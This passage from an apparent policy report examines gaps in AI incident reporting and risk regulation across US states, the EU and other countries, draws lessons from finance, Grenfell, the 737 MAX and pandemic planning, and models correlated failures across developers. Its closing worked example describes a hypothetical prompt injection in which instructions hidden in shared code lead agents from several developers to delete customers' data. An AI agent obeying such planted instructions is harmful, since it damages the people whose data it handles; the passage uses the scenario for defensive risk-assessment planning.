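LawAI notes that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California's SB 53 does. This lets developers apply one test in three states, but if California's definition leaves out the Hugging Face breach, so do the other two. Landau's argument about reviewers applies here, because three laws that omit the same incidents cover little more than one law would.

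New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, and that a new office in the state's financial regulator would publish annual reports. The new office could draw attention to patterns across companies, but the incident reports will cover only the kinds of event that developers already report to California.

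### Two kinds of authority in Europe

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, divides incident reports between the AI Office and national authorities, much as it divides supervision. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 73 will require the provider of such a system to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened.

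Suppose recruitment companies in France, Germany and Italy all build their software on Birch's model, and all three products unlawfully reject older applicants. Each national authority might hear about only one product and blame the company that sold it. The Act reduces this danger by requiring national authorities to notify the Commission of serious incidents, so its officials should see all three reports and could trace them to the same model.

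The information therefore reaches one place, which is better than in the United States. But these articles concern incidents that have already happened, and neither they nor the AI Office's investigative powers require anyone to estimate the total remaining risk.

### Standards written for narrower systems

Regulators often leave technical detail to standards bodies, so regulation can have the same gaps as the standards. Ziosi and colleagues find that most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow AI (systems with a limited purpose). Their examples are ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, two international standards from 2023.

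ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that an organisation work out its role, for example as a producer, provider or customer of AI. This is simple for a hospital that buys a program for reading X-rays. It is harder with general-purpose models, because companies such as Microsoft and Google develop AI and also provide it to others, and a customer who trains a model further partly becomes a producer. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list everything a system depends on, or to record who is responsible where two components meet. Alder and Birch could both follow the standard carefully and still disagree about who should test Birch's agent on text from Alder's model.

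*Open Problems* also lists the groups best placed to work on each unsolved problem. All fourteen problems in its chapters on planning and evaluating risk involve at least two groups. Standards bodies appear in seven of them and regulators in five. Three of the problems are especially relevant here:

| Problem | Groups best placed to work on it |
|---|---|
| Drawing boundaries for systems made from many companies' components | Regulators, developers, supply-chain experts, standards bodies |
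| Measuring risk so that a build-up across developers is visible | Developers, safety researchers and outside evaluators, standards bodies, intergovernmental bodies |
| Deciding whether the combined risks of a system are acceptable | Developers, researchers, specialists in particular risks, standards bodies |

The table's row closest to aggregate risk does not list national regulators, although they are the most likely to have the power to collect records from several developers. Ziosi and colleagues are describing a research agenda, which can have many contributors and no leader, and they deliberately avoid proposing solutions, so the omission does not prove that anyone has neglected the problem. But a standards body could reasonably read the table and wait for someone else to start.

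Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European Commission has to request such a standard and list it in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have been working on the Commission's request for AI standards since 2023 and missed their original deadline of April 2025. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard covers them.

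A harmonised standard might describe how to judge residual risk, but the company would still make the first judgement about its own product. A national authority could later disagree and, under Article 82, order the company to act on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It is therefore reasonably clear who decides about a single product and who can overrule that decision, but neither the company nor the authority has to consider the same risk from competing products.

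The Act also sets no figure for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues contrast frontier AI with the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A standards committee could set similar limits for AI, but its technical experts would then be deciding how much risk the public should bear. If the committee and politicians each expect the other to set the limits, companies will keep choosing their own.

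### Readiness in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) provides some evidence on whether these gaps are common. Researchers examined laws, official websites and other public records in 24 countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil. They asked 130 yes-or-no questions, grouped under 22 indicators, and gave each country one of five grades on each indicator. The two highest grades meant that a country had "relatively stable arrangements".

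| Arrangement | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Writing and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring signs of risk | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies | 14 |
| Warning other countries and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Defining the boundaries of responsibility | About 6 |
| Restricting or controlling deployment | 5 |

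Most of these countries were better at setting up institutions than at connecting them. Sixteen monitored signs of risk, but only six had a working system that required companies to report incidents to officials. Without such reports, an authority can follow the news and publish warnings, but it will learn about many failures only if a company chooses to disclose them.

Some of the 18 countries that missed the top two grades for incident reporting may still have had reporting rules. To get one of those grades, a country needed an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of officials receiving or handling a specific incident since 2024. A country that had recently passed a good law but had not yet published a case fell short.

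To assess responsibility, the researchers looked for legal duties on developers, providers, deployers, end users and regulators. A country needed rules for at least four of these five groups and evidence that officials had applied them. This is a reasonable measure of whether the law assigns duties, but all five groups could have clear duties about individual products without anyone having to assess the products together. None of the 22 indicators directly measures whether anyone adds up the risk from several developers.

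The study may also make secretive countries look less prepared than they are, because the researchers recorded a "no" whenever they found no evidence in the sources they searched. They chose countries partly because public information was available, and warn against applying the results elsewhere. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the programme behind the study, and its contributors included companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, which have an interest in how governments divide responsibility. The basic pattern is still plausible, since the same problems appear in the American laws.

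### Rivals for the same territory

Some politicians in Washington were trying to keep AI work for themselves, whereas Buzbee's theory predicts that officials will leave a shared problem to one another. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January 2027, had declined to rule out a select committee on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that several future heads of existing committees opposed such a panel because it could take work from them. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December.

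These politicians wanted more responsibility for AI, or at least did not want to lose what they had. One reason may be that the subject had become important to voters. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. A chair who questions a famous executive on television gets immediate credit, which removes one of the disincentives Buzbee describes.

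This kind of competition is useful when a risk is already in the news. More than two dozen House members have also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help assess the causes of AI malfunctions. The caucus is informal and cannot compel companies to produce records, but its members volunteered for the work.

The same rivalry for attention and power can keep a gap open. Suppose one committee oversees commerce, another homeland security and a third the courts. Each may work hard on its own part of AI and fight any proposal for a committee that would look at all three areas. A dull but important task, such as checking whether ten developers' reports describe the same danger, would bring none of them much publicity, so they would leave it to somebody else.

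### More reports without more coverage

Competing bills can also create overlapping duties. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act on the same day in July. The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the FRONTIER Act would require reports to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. If both became law alongside the rules in California and New York, a developer whose model injured somebody might have to send four reports about the injury.

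If each of the four reports took 50 hours, the developer would spend 200 hours describing one injury. A breach that began in a test and hurt nobody might still fall outside at least three of the four laws. The extra paperwork would not help close that gap, and could widen it if the same small team also had to investigate near misses that no law required it to report.

Ziosi and colleagues also argue that companies find it harder to settle on one coherent way of managing risk when they must follow both AI laws and the rules of a particular industry. They mention "crosswalks", documents that match the requirements of one set of rules with those of another. A crosswalk can reduce duplication, and might also reveal a risk that neither set covers if its writer looks for omissions as well as matches.

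A more drastic remedy would be to replace state rules with federal law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. This would save developers some work, but if Congress repeated California's narrow definition, no state could add a duty to report breaches like the one in July. In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline that would override only weaker state laws. Lieu also opposes barring states from setting stricter rules than Congress does. If states kept that power, they could fill gaps that Congress had missed. This would create some duplication, which the authorities could reduce by accepting the same form.

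## Does naming a responsible body work? Finance, building safety, aviation and pandemics

An obvious remedy for gaps between AI regulators is to name one body that must assess the risks that fall between them. Other fields have had disasters both with and without such a body. Before the 2008 financial crisis and the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, many organisations shared responsibility for the risk. When two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, and when Covid-19 reached the United Kingdom, a particular public body was responsible in each case but still misjudged the danger. Four questions help compare these cases: who was responsible, what information they could get, what they could compel others to do, and who checked their work.

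### American finance before and after 2008

Before 2008, several federal agencies supervised American banks, another supervised securities firms, and the states supervised insurers. None of them had a duty to watch the financial system as a whole.

The insurance group AIG shows why this was dangerous. One of its units had guaranteed huge quantities of mortgage investments for banks. State officials supervised AIG's insurance companies, while the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings banks, supervised the group because AIG owned a savings bank. Each bank knew what AIG had promised it, but not what AIG had promised others. In September 2008 AIG could not pay, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to prevent a wider collapse. AIG formally had a group supervisor, but that agency specialised in home loans and had no duty to consider how AIG's failure would affect the rest of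 the financial system.

In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. According to the Council's own account in the Federal Register (2026), its purposes include identifying risks to financial stability from large, interconnected companies and responding to new threats. The Council can collect information from regulators, ask a research office for data, and identify gaps in regulation. Anyone with a similar duty to look for gaps in AI regulation would have had a reason to notice Alder's unreleased model.

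The Council is mostly limited to making recommendations to other regulators. Its strongest power is to designate a nonbank company whose failure or activities could threaten financial stability. Designation takes a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and sets stricter standards for it.

In 2013 and 2014 the Council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. GE Capital shrank by more than half and lost its designation in 2016, so designation could change what a company did. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation, partly because the Council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble and had ignored the cost of designation to the company.

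Under 2019 guidance, the Council would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the costs, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026). Before designating a company, it would try to address the risky activity wherever it occurred. The Council relaxed this approach in 2023 and proposed restoring it in March 2026.

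A test of costs and benefits sounds reasonable, but it is hard to apply to rare disasters:

yearly benefit = reduction in the yearly chance of failure × cost of failure

Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $400 billion, and stricter supervision would halve the chance of failure. If the chance without stricter supervision is one in 500 a year, the supervision is worth $400 million a year. If it is one in 1,000, the supervision is worth $200 million. If the supervision costs $300 million a year, the decision depends on which estimate is right, and too few such companies have failed for anybody to know. An AI authority applying the same test would have even less evidence.

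American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the Council has designated no company in more than a decade, and that the last designated companies lost that status during President Trump's first term. The number of designations doesn't show whether no other company was dangerous enough or the power became too difficult to use.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after its customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and Signature Bank and First Republic failed within two months. All three had a federal supervisor, and the Council's power to designate firms did not cover them. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff had not fully appreciated Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make the bank fix the ones they did find. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of bonds at many banks at once, which is the kind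 of shared weakness the Council exists to notice. The Council could have urged the supervisors to act sooner, but it had no power to act in their place.

One part of the 2026 proposal would give the Council's advice more force. In certain cases, the Council would write to a regulator about a risk and ask it to reply in writing, by a set date, saying what it proposed to do. The regulator could still decide to do nothing, but it would have to say so in writing, which in Buzbee's terms would make it easier to blame.

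The proposal also shows how much a body's job can change without a new law. The Council would start considering whether burdensome regulation was slowing economic growth, and would treat this as a possible risk to financial stability. A future Council could therefore spend much of its time looking for rules to remove.

### Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, blamed decades of government failure, a careless construction industry and dishonest manufacturers, according to Housing Today's *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry*.

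Civil Service World's *fire safety functions should be combined in one department* reports that the Inquiry also found regulation had become "too complex and fragmented". The housing department was responsible for the Building Regulations and the official guidance on them, the Home Office for the fire services, and the business department for construction products. Local councils and private companies checked building work, and other private companies tested and certified materials.

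Responsibility was just as confused on the building site, where the architect, the main contractor and the cladding subcontractor each assumed that someone else was responsible for the cladding's fire safety. This resembles the unrepaired signal at the steel plant.

But the danger was known, and the housing department was clearly responsible for part of it. In 2001 a large test for the government showed that cladding of the type later used at Grenfell burned violently. The department neither published the results nor tightened its rules. In 2013, after a fire at another London tower had killed six people, a coroner asked the department to review its fire safety guidance, and it had not finished by 2017. The department wrote that guidance and could have changed it. The Inquiry called the department "poorly run, complacent and defensive", and a clearer division of responsibility would not have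 cured those faults.

The Inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would report to one minister and would oversee, test and certify construction products. Gowling WLG's *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2 report published* notes that responsibility remained dispersed even under the Building Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2022 in response to the fire. Manufacturers would have to give the regulator all of a product's test results, not just the favorable ones. This rule would also be useful for AI, since a developer that tested its fraud filter five times could otherwise show an auditor only the best result.

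According to the UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026), one department is now responsible for fire safety, and in January 2026 the government moved the Building Safety Regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive as a step towards the single regulator. Almost nine years after the fire, the single regulator still did not exist. The government had received 184 responses to a consultation on the new regulator's design and planned to legislate later in the current Parliament.

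The government also rejected the part of the plan that would have the single regulator test products and issue certificates. The regulator would then have a conflict of interest, because it would be checking a system that relied on its own certificates. The government instead proposes that a national regulator license private certifiers. Avoiding this conflict is a good reason to keep some duties apart, even when most of them belong together. Much will depend on how strictly the regulator treats the certifiers.

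A named department could still misunderstand its own rules. In an earlier response, the government said that developers of high-rise buildings already had to submit a fire safety strategy with their applications for building work. The progress report admits that this was wrong and adds that there is no agreed definition of such a strategy.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The main responsibilities for the 737 MAX were clear. Boeing had to design a safe aircraft that met the rules, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether to certify it. The FAA could refuse, so it had more power over Boeing than any American regulator has over an AI developer.

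The FAA certified the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that readings from a single faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push each aircraft's nose down. MCAS did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

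After the second crash, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the flight controls. Their findings appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA was not completely unaware of MCAS, but information about it reached separate groups in fragments:

- Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds. It did not update the certification plans to describe this.
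- Many of the documents were revisions of those for an older 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them.
- The FAA received a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment too late to influence the design. Important assumptions remained in Boeing's internal papers.
- During certification, MCAS disappeared from the draft manual for pilots. The FAA board that judged training needs was therefore not fully aware of it.

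One of those assumptions was that pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second:

movement before the pilot responds = 0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing expected pilots to cope with that. A pilot who took eight seconds would face twice as much. The reviewers found no research supporting the official guidance behind the assumption, and a NASA study had found that working airline pilots responded much more slowly.

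Boeing also had to show that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than one in 10 million. Its calculation included a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in a particular, rarely used range of conditions, which allowed MCAS itself to fail as often as one time in 10,000. The reviewers objected that the one in 1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing test flights, and that using it this way was not standard practice. Without it, MCAS would have had to be a thousand times more reliable. Readers can easily miss this kind of error in a summary that gives only the final result.

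The FAA's rules further limited what it examined. Because the MAX was a new version of an existing aircraft, the assessment concentrated on what had changed and what those changes affected. The sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air had not changed, and MCAS did not affect it, so the rules did not require Boeing and the FAA to examine how the sensor affected MCAS. That dangerous interaction lay at the kind of boundary Leveson warns about.

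The FAA's local office for Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. Boeing's organisation for doing certification work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people. The FAA at first let Boeing accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans for the MAX, and later delegated more. It initially kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself, then delegated those too. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did this work.

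The Joint Authorities Technical Review concludes that delegation, which most aviation authorities practise, need not reduce safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved. It also concludes that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. European and Canadian authorities had also reviewed how Boeing developed the aircraft, but neither prevented the accidents.

An AI authority could easily repeat this mistake. If it received a developer's conclusions but not the assumptions behind them, it could approve a model without knowing what the approval depended on. A small staff would make this more likely, and one current proposal for an American AI authority includes no budget.

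### Planning for the wrong pandemic

British ministers and officials knew that a pandemic was likely sooner or later, and their risk assessments consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. Under the "lead government department" model, one department leads planning for each kind of emergency, and for pandemics this was the Department of Health and Social Care. *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), nevertheless concludes that the country was ill prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic.

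The national risk assessment contained two scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, an influenza pandemic might kill 820,000 people and any other new disease might kill 200. By June 2023, the UK had officially recorded over 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, more than a thousand times the figure for a new disease other than influenza.

The low figure came from the outbreak of SARS, a related virus, in 2002 and 2003. An expert committee had advised that an outbreak on that scale was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate the chance or effects of anything worse. The health department used SARS as its only model anyway. Planners therefore saw little need to prepare separately for a new disease that spread like influenza but was not influenza. They also concentrated on coping with deaths rather than stopping the spread, so they paid too little attention to large-scale testing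 and contact tracing.

Like the department, experts throughout the Western world overlooked this and considered influenza the greatest threat. Hallett accepts that it was and still is, but she criticises the government for preparing for almost nothing else.

The department also lacked authority over the rest of government. It needed the Home Office to set up health checks at the border and the Treasury to pay people to stay at home. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, had an emergencies secretariat, but the secretariat's director described it as mainly a "co-ordinating" body. A committee of ministers had been able to back preparations with the Prime Minister's authority, but it last met in February 2017, and the government formally removed it in July 2019. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that "too much was asked" of the health department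 early in the pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

Having more bodies did not produce more independent thinking. Two official boards did overlapping work on influenza, and neither considered other pandemics. The Scottish government's 2018 risk assessment was largely the UK assessment with Scottish population figures, and the Welsh government relied on the UK assessment. In Landau's terms, these reviewers all used the same method, so they shared its mistake.

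Hallett recommends abolishing the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society, and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. This would probably help with the problem of authority, but it would not by itself have corrected the scenarios, because the secretariat that produced the national risk assessment was already part of the Cabinet Office. Nobody outside government reviewed that assessment until 2021, a year into the pandemic.

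Hallett's other recommendations address this weakness more directly. She wants planners to consider a wider range of scenarios, outside "red teams" to challenge official advice, and an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. Governments would also have to report to their legislatures at least every three years. The UK government published its response in January 2025 and has since said it has made significant changes to its crisis structures. It is difficult to judge those changes before another emergency.

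### What the four failures had in common

The table compares the position before each disaster.

| Case | Who was responsible | What they could see | What they could compel | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US finance before 2008 | Separate regulators, with none for the whole system | The companies or markets they supervised | Changes at those companies | Nobody checked the total |
| Grenfell Tower | Three departments, local councils and private companies | Parts of the evidence, including the test in 2001 | The housing department could change its guidance | A coroner could ask for changes but not order them |
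| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing for the design, the FAA for approving it | The FAA saw scattered and outdated descriptions of MCAS | The FAA could refuse approval | Foreign authorities reviewed some of the work |
| UK pandemic planning | The health department, with the Cabinet Office as coordinator | Expert advice, mostly through a single influenza scenario | Little outside the health department | No outside review of the national risk assessment until 2021 |

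Lack of power does not explain all four failures. The health department could not direct other ministries, but the FAA could have kept the MAX on the ground and the housing department could have changed its guidance. Lack of a responsible body does not explain them all either, since the FAA was clearly responsible for certifying aircraft.

In every case, though, people assessed one part of the danger at a time, while the harm depended on how the parts combined. Financial regulators looked at separate companies, the building industry at separate products and contracts, the FAA at changes to an existing design, and pandemic planners at one disease. Combustible panels were far more dangerous on the outside of a tall block of flats whose residents had been told to stay inside during a fire. A new virus also led to restrictions that damaged schooling and the economy, and the risk assessments had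 hardly considered that damage.

Outside scrutiny was also weak or late. No independent party had both the information to find the central mistake and the power to get it corrected in time. The expert committee on dangerous diseases gave a sensible warning and the coroner made a sensible request, but the departments that received them did not have to act. The FAA was supposed to check Boeing independently, but it relied on Boeing for most of its information.

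Naming an owner might have made the most difference in finance, where a body responsible for the whole system could have asked what would happen to the banks if AIG failed. At Grenfell, a single regulator might have connected the 2001 test with the products on sale, provided it was better run than the housing department. Naming an owner would have changed nothing for the MAX or the pandemic, because each already had one. Fuller information, more specialist staff and an outsider with the right to question the assumptions might have helped in those two cases.

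### Why the comparison may be unfair to owners

Governments often hold public inquiries into disasters but rarely into dangers that a competent official noticed and removed, so judging by inquiries alone makes bodies named as responsible for a risk look worse than they are.

Suppose a country faces 1,000 serious risks, of which 900 have an owner. Owners fail to control 1 per cent of their risks, causing nine disasters. Of the 100 risks without an owner, 5 per cent get out of control, causing five more. Someone who read the inquiries into all 14 disasters would learn that most involved risks with an owner, even though having an owner cut the chance of disaster by 80 per cent.

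Aviation probably has many such unseen successes. The MAX reviewers put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and they credit certification with a major part in this record. The same arrangements that failed with MCAS had therefore worked for a very large number of other systems. Four well-known failures are good evidence that naming an owner can fail, and of how it fails, but not of how often it succeeds.

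These fields also had more time than AI regulators do. Boeing applied for certification of the MAX in June 2012 and received it almost five years later. Parts of the design dated from the 1960s. Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, changed several times within half a year. If an AI authority took as long as the British government has spent on a construction regulator, the models it set out to assess would be long obsolete.

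Older fields also have longer accident records, although these can be less informative than they seem. British officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year because there had been three in the twentieth century. With so few events, standard statistical methods would allow for anything from about 0.6 to 9 per cent. No frontier AI model has yet caused a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, but there have been only a few years in which one could. Even if the chance were 50 per cent a year, four years would pass without a disaster about 6 per cent of the time. An AI authority would therefore have to learn mostly from tests and near misses, including breaches in which nobody was hurt.

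## Can anyone assess the total?

An authority with money, access and legal power could still be unable to estimate the aggregate risk from AI. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic and would remain even if every developer estimated its own risk perfectly.

### Five risks of 1 per cent

As an illustration, suppose five developers each accept a 1 per cent chance per year that their models cause a catastrophe. If the five chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

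total = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^5 = 4.9 per cent

If one hidden flaw would cause all five catastrophes together, the total risk is only 1 per cent. The table shows how much this total depends on how the failures are related.

| Relationship between the failures | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance of all five in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen in the same year | 5% | 0 |
| They are independent | 4.9% | One in 10 billion |
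| A shared flaw accounts for half of each developer's risk | 3.0% | About 0.5% |
| They always happen together | 1% | 1% |

Dependence raises the chance of a year without any catastrophe, but also the chance of several at once. The last row may be the worst despite having the lowest total, because a hospital whose AI system failed could not switch to another developer's.

To hold the total at 1 per cent, each of five independent developers would have to keep its own risk near 0.2 per cent. Now add a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe from interactions between the companies' models, which no company assesses:

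total = 1 − (0.99^5 × 0.98) = 6.8 per cent

With that extra risk, the total would exceed 1 per cent even if all five developers reduced their own risks to zero.

The result also depends on the event and period chosen. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm can look unlikely in any one interaction with an AI system and likely over a year of interactions. If a conversation has a one in a million chance of causing serious harm, a million independent conversations have a 63 per cent chance of causing it at least once. A risk of 4.9 per cent a year becomes 39 per cent over ten years.

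### What no single company can see

Alder would have the same evidence about its own 1 per cent in every row of the table. To know which row was right, it would have to know whether the other four companies' models would fail at the same time and for the same reason.

There is some evidence that models from different companies do fail alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 language models questions from ten sets of tests, and had each model answer every question five times. For each pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. Two models can do this by chance, especially if one wrong answer is tempting, so they used the other 36 models to estimate how much agreement to expect:

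excess agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. Tieman and Markou also measured how similar two models' writing was, partly by how much extra space a compression program needed to store both models' responses instead of one model's. Excess agreement averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among the least similar, so even the least similar pairs tended to share mistakes. Similarity in the meaning of the responses barely predicted excess agreement, which averaged 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least.

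*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The models may have seen some of the answers in training. Human forecasters' errors would probably show some correlation too, since a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists similar designs, overlapping training data and similar training methods as reasons for models to share weaknesses.

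Wrong answers in a test are very different from a catastrophe, so these figures cannot supply the values in the table. But they make it unwise to assume independence just because the models come from different companies.

Failures can also have a common cause outside the models' design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a few models support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault could affect several of them at once. Insurers would have to pay for some of the damage but may not know how much. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), over 90 per cent of their exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in "silent coverage", policies that do not explicitly address the risk or charge for it.

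### The case against a number

The arithmetic above assumes that each developer's 1 per cent is right. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' safety frameworks, published between December 2023 and March 2025, and argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers have no sound basis for such figures. Engineers know roughly how many people a bridge collapse could kill, but nobody can set a comparable limit for frontier AI, and some developers mention human extinction as a possible outcome.

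The frameworks mostly list dangers that the companies' staff have thought of. Such a list is neither complete nor representative, so controlling everything on it might still leave most of the risk. Tests have a similar weakness, because they may miss some of a model's abilities. Collman and colleagues also criticise Anthropic for leaving highly persuasive AI out of its commitments on the grounds that nobody understood it well enough. They would have accepted the omission if there had been evidence that the risk was below a stated figure. Leaving out a poorly understood risk treats it as zero, when the poor understanding is a reason to widen the estimate.

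Some of these frameworks have changed a great deal since then, but no framework can list a danger that nobody has imagined.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that with frontier AI, people may not even be able to list the events.

More modelling does not necessarily reduce uncertainty either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated yearly losses for nine kinds of cyberattack, and in almost every case the range of plausible estimates widened as the AI became more capable. No single factor explained the spread, so better data on any one factor would not be enough.

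Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for adding up individual risks, such as a weighted sum, but there is little research on whether these suit frontier AI, whose harms range from financial losses to violations of human rights. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the total unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

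A false total could do harm. Suppose an authority studies twelve scenarios and reports a combined risk of 1 per cent a year, but a thirteenth scenario that nobody thought of carries a risk of 5 per cent. The true total is about 6 per cent, but legislators who read the report may decide that no new law is necessary.

However, Collman and colleagues still want every developer to publish its total risk, including a figure for dangers that nobody has foreseen, and explain how it arrived at each number. Others can then criticise the figure, even if it is a guess. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed were willing to make such guesses. They put five of 24 risks above a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, even with cost-effective safeguards.

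Publishing a rough range with its assumptions is reasonable, but letting a company proceed merely because its estimate is below a limit is much riskier. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that, until the methods improve, estimates inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company whose estimate is above the limit might have to notify its regulator or carry out more tests.

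### Useful work without a number

Insurers and central banks already study combined losses without first agreeing on how likely a disaster is. *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*, from Lloyd's of London, describes how a large insurance market does this. Insurers at Lloyd's operate through groups called syndicates, which must all estimate their losses from the same events, such as a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake or a cyberattack. Lloyd's then monitors the total. Each syndicate must also devise two scenarios of its own for large losses that the shared scenarios do not capture, so Lloyd's does not rely only on events it thought of itself.

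The Bank of England (2024) asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, investment funds and other firms how they would respond to the same hypothetical market shock. It repeated the questions over several rounds to explore how one firm's actions would affect others. Many of the non-bank firms expected to borrow extra cash from banks, but the banks generally did not plan to lend it. Each firm's plan might have looked sensible on its own. The Bank concluded that it would not have found this kind of mismatch by studying one sector at a time.

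An AI authority could look for similar mismatches without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It could list scenarios, record who has assessed each one, compare the companies' assumptions and publish what nobody has covered. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that tracing how a hazard could lead to harm can itself reduce uncertainty.

Speed would be a problem. The Bank of England's first exercise ran from June 2023 to November 2024. In its second, the *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), participants received the scenario about six months after the launch. An AI authority would have to work much faster, probably with fewer companies and narrower scenarios.

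### One risk in seven steps

The following example, which uses invented findings, shows a procedure that combines these ideas. Suppose a public body is responsible for the combined risk from five developers (Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm). The body is worried that somebody could hide an instruction in shared computer code, and that AI agents from several companies would read it and delete data belonging to those companies' customers.

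1. Define the harm. The owner settles on an event in which agents from at least two developers obey the same hidden instruction and delete data at 100 or more organisations within a year. It needs incident reports and technical advice to write this definition, and a legal remit that covers harm involving several companies.

2. Collect scenarios. The owner sends the scenario to all five developers and asks each to add two of its own. Elm's engineers suggest that an agent might copy the instruction into new code and so spread it. The owner needs the developers' knowledge of their models, including unreleased ones, and the power to require an answer. Without that power, it could start with the plans that organisations had filed voluntarily in a Scenario Response Registry like Mengesha's.

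3. Record who has assessed each part. Alder has tested whether its agents write hidden instructions, and Birch has tested whether its agents obey instructions in emails. Nobody has tested instructions in code. The owner needs the dates, scope and results of these tests, and the power to demand them from developers and from the companies that host code.

4. Compare assumptions. Birch assumes that the hosting company removes malicious code, while the hosting company assumes that agents ignore instructions from strangers. To find this mismatch, the owner needs the reasoning behind each company's conclusions. It also needs the power to read confidential papers and to ask one company about another's assumption without revealing trade secrets.

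5. Test the models together. The owner hides 1,000 different instructions in code and gives the code to all five companies' agents in an isolated system. Each agent obeys 100 of them. If the failures were independent, only about one instruction in 100,000 would fool all five agents, but 60 of the 1,000 do. The owner needs access to current models, a secure place to run them, and the power to order the test if a developer refuses.

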